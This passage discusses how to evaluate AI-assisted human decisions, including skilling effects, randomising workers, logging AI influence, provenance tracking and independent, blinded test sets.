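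Workers who often see scores may also decide differently when they don't have one. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" as the difference in results between people who have lost access to advice and people who never had it. A similar difference can appear in the decisions themselves. Suppose workers screen in 60 per cent of a certain kind of call if they have never used a score, and 90 per cent if they can see one. After a year with the tool, workers might screen in 75 per cent of the calls for which the agency hides the score. The tool would still have influenced those decisions, so comparing them with the same workers' assisted decisions would make the score's effect look like 15 percentage points instead of 30.

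Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this problem. They recommend randomising the workers instead of the cases, with some always using the tool, some never using it, and others starting or stopping at different times. The workers who never use it would also provide the training decisions least influenced by the tool. An agency would need enough of these workers to keep the next model from learning only the habits of two or three people.

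Logging matters because the AI's influence on a decision is hard to reconstruct later. *Better Together?* had to use discussion notes to find out whether teams had consulted the score. The notes showed that they had in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available, but some teams may have looked without writing it down. A useful log would record the model's version, the score, when the worker saw it, the first and final decisions, and whether a default or a rule determined the result.

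With such a log, a developer can avoid counting one AI opinion as many human ones. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this idea on language models in a simulation where people repeat an AI system's reports without adding evidence, and do so more often when the system is confident. Tracking where the reports came from reduced drift and error by 65 to 91 per cent on average. Real records are harder to sort, because a doctor who agrees with the advice may have copied it or reached the same conclusion alone. Recording the doctor's own judgement before they see the advice would help to separate the two.

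Developers need an independent test set to notice that quality is falling. On the falling curve, every model matches its users' decisions perfectly, but a test against the right answers would give 0.90 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. A hundred cases would usually be enough to detect a drop that large. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests for AI systems that grade other systems' clinical notes, and its advice applies here too. The cases must never have informed development, and the assessors shouldn't know which system produced an answer. If developers repeatedly use the results to improve the model, the set stops being independent, so they need fresh cases for decisions about releases.

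Assessors should also work without seeing the AI's answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms. They recommend reviewing a random sample of cases where the AI and the clinician agree, since both may have made the same mistake. They also recommend reporting results separately for cases on which clinicians were divided. Knee X-rays like the 23 that the panel couldn't settle would then stay in the test set, marked as unsettled. Forcing each one into "healthy" or "diseased" would favour whichever model classifies doubtful cases the way the assessors do.
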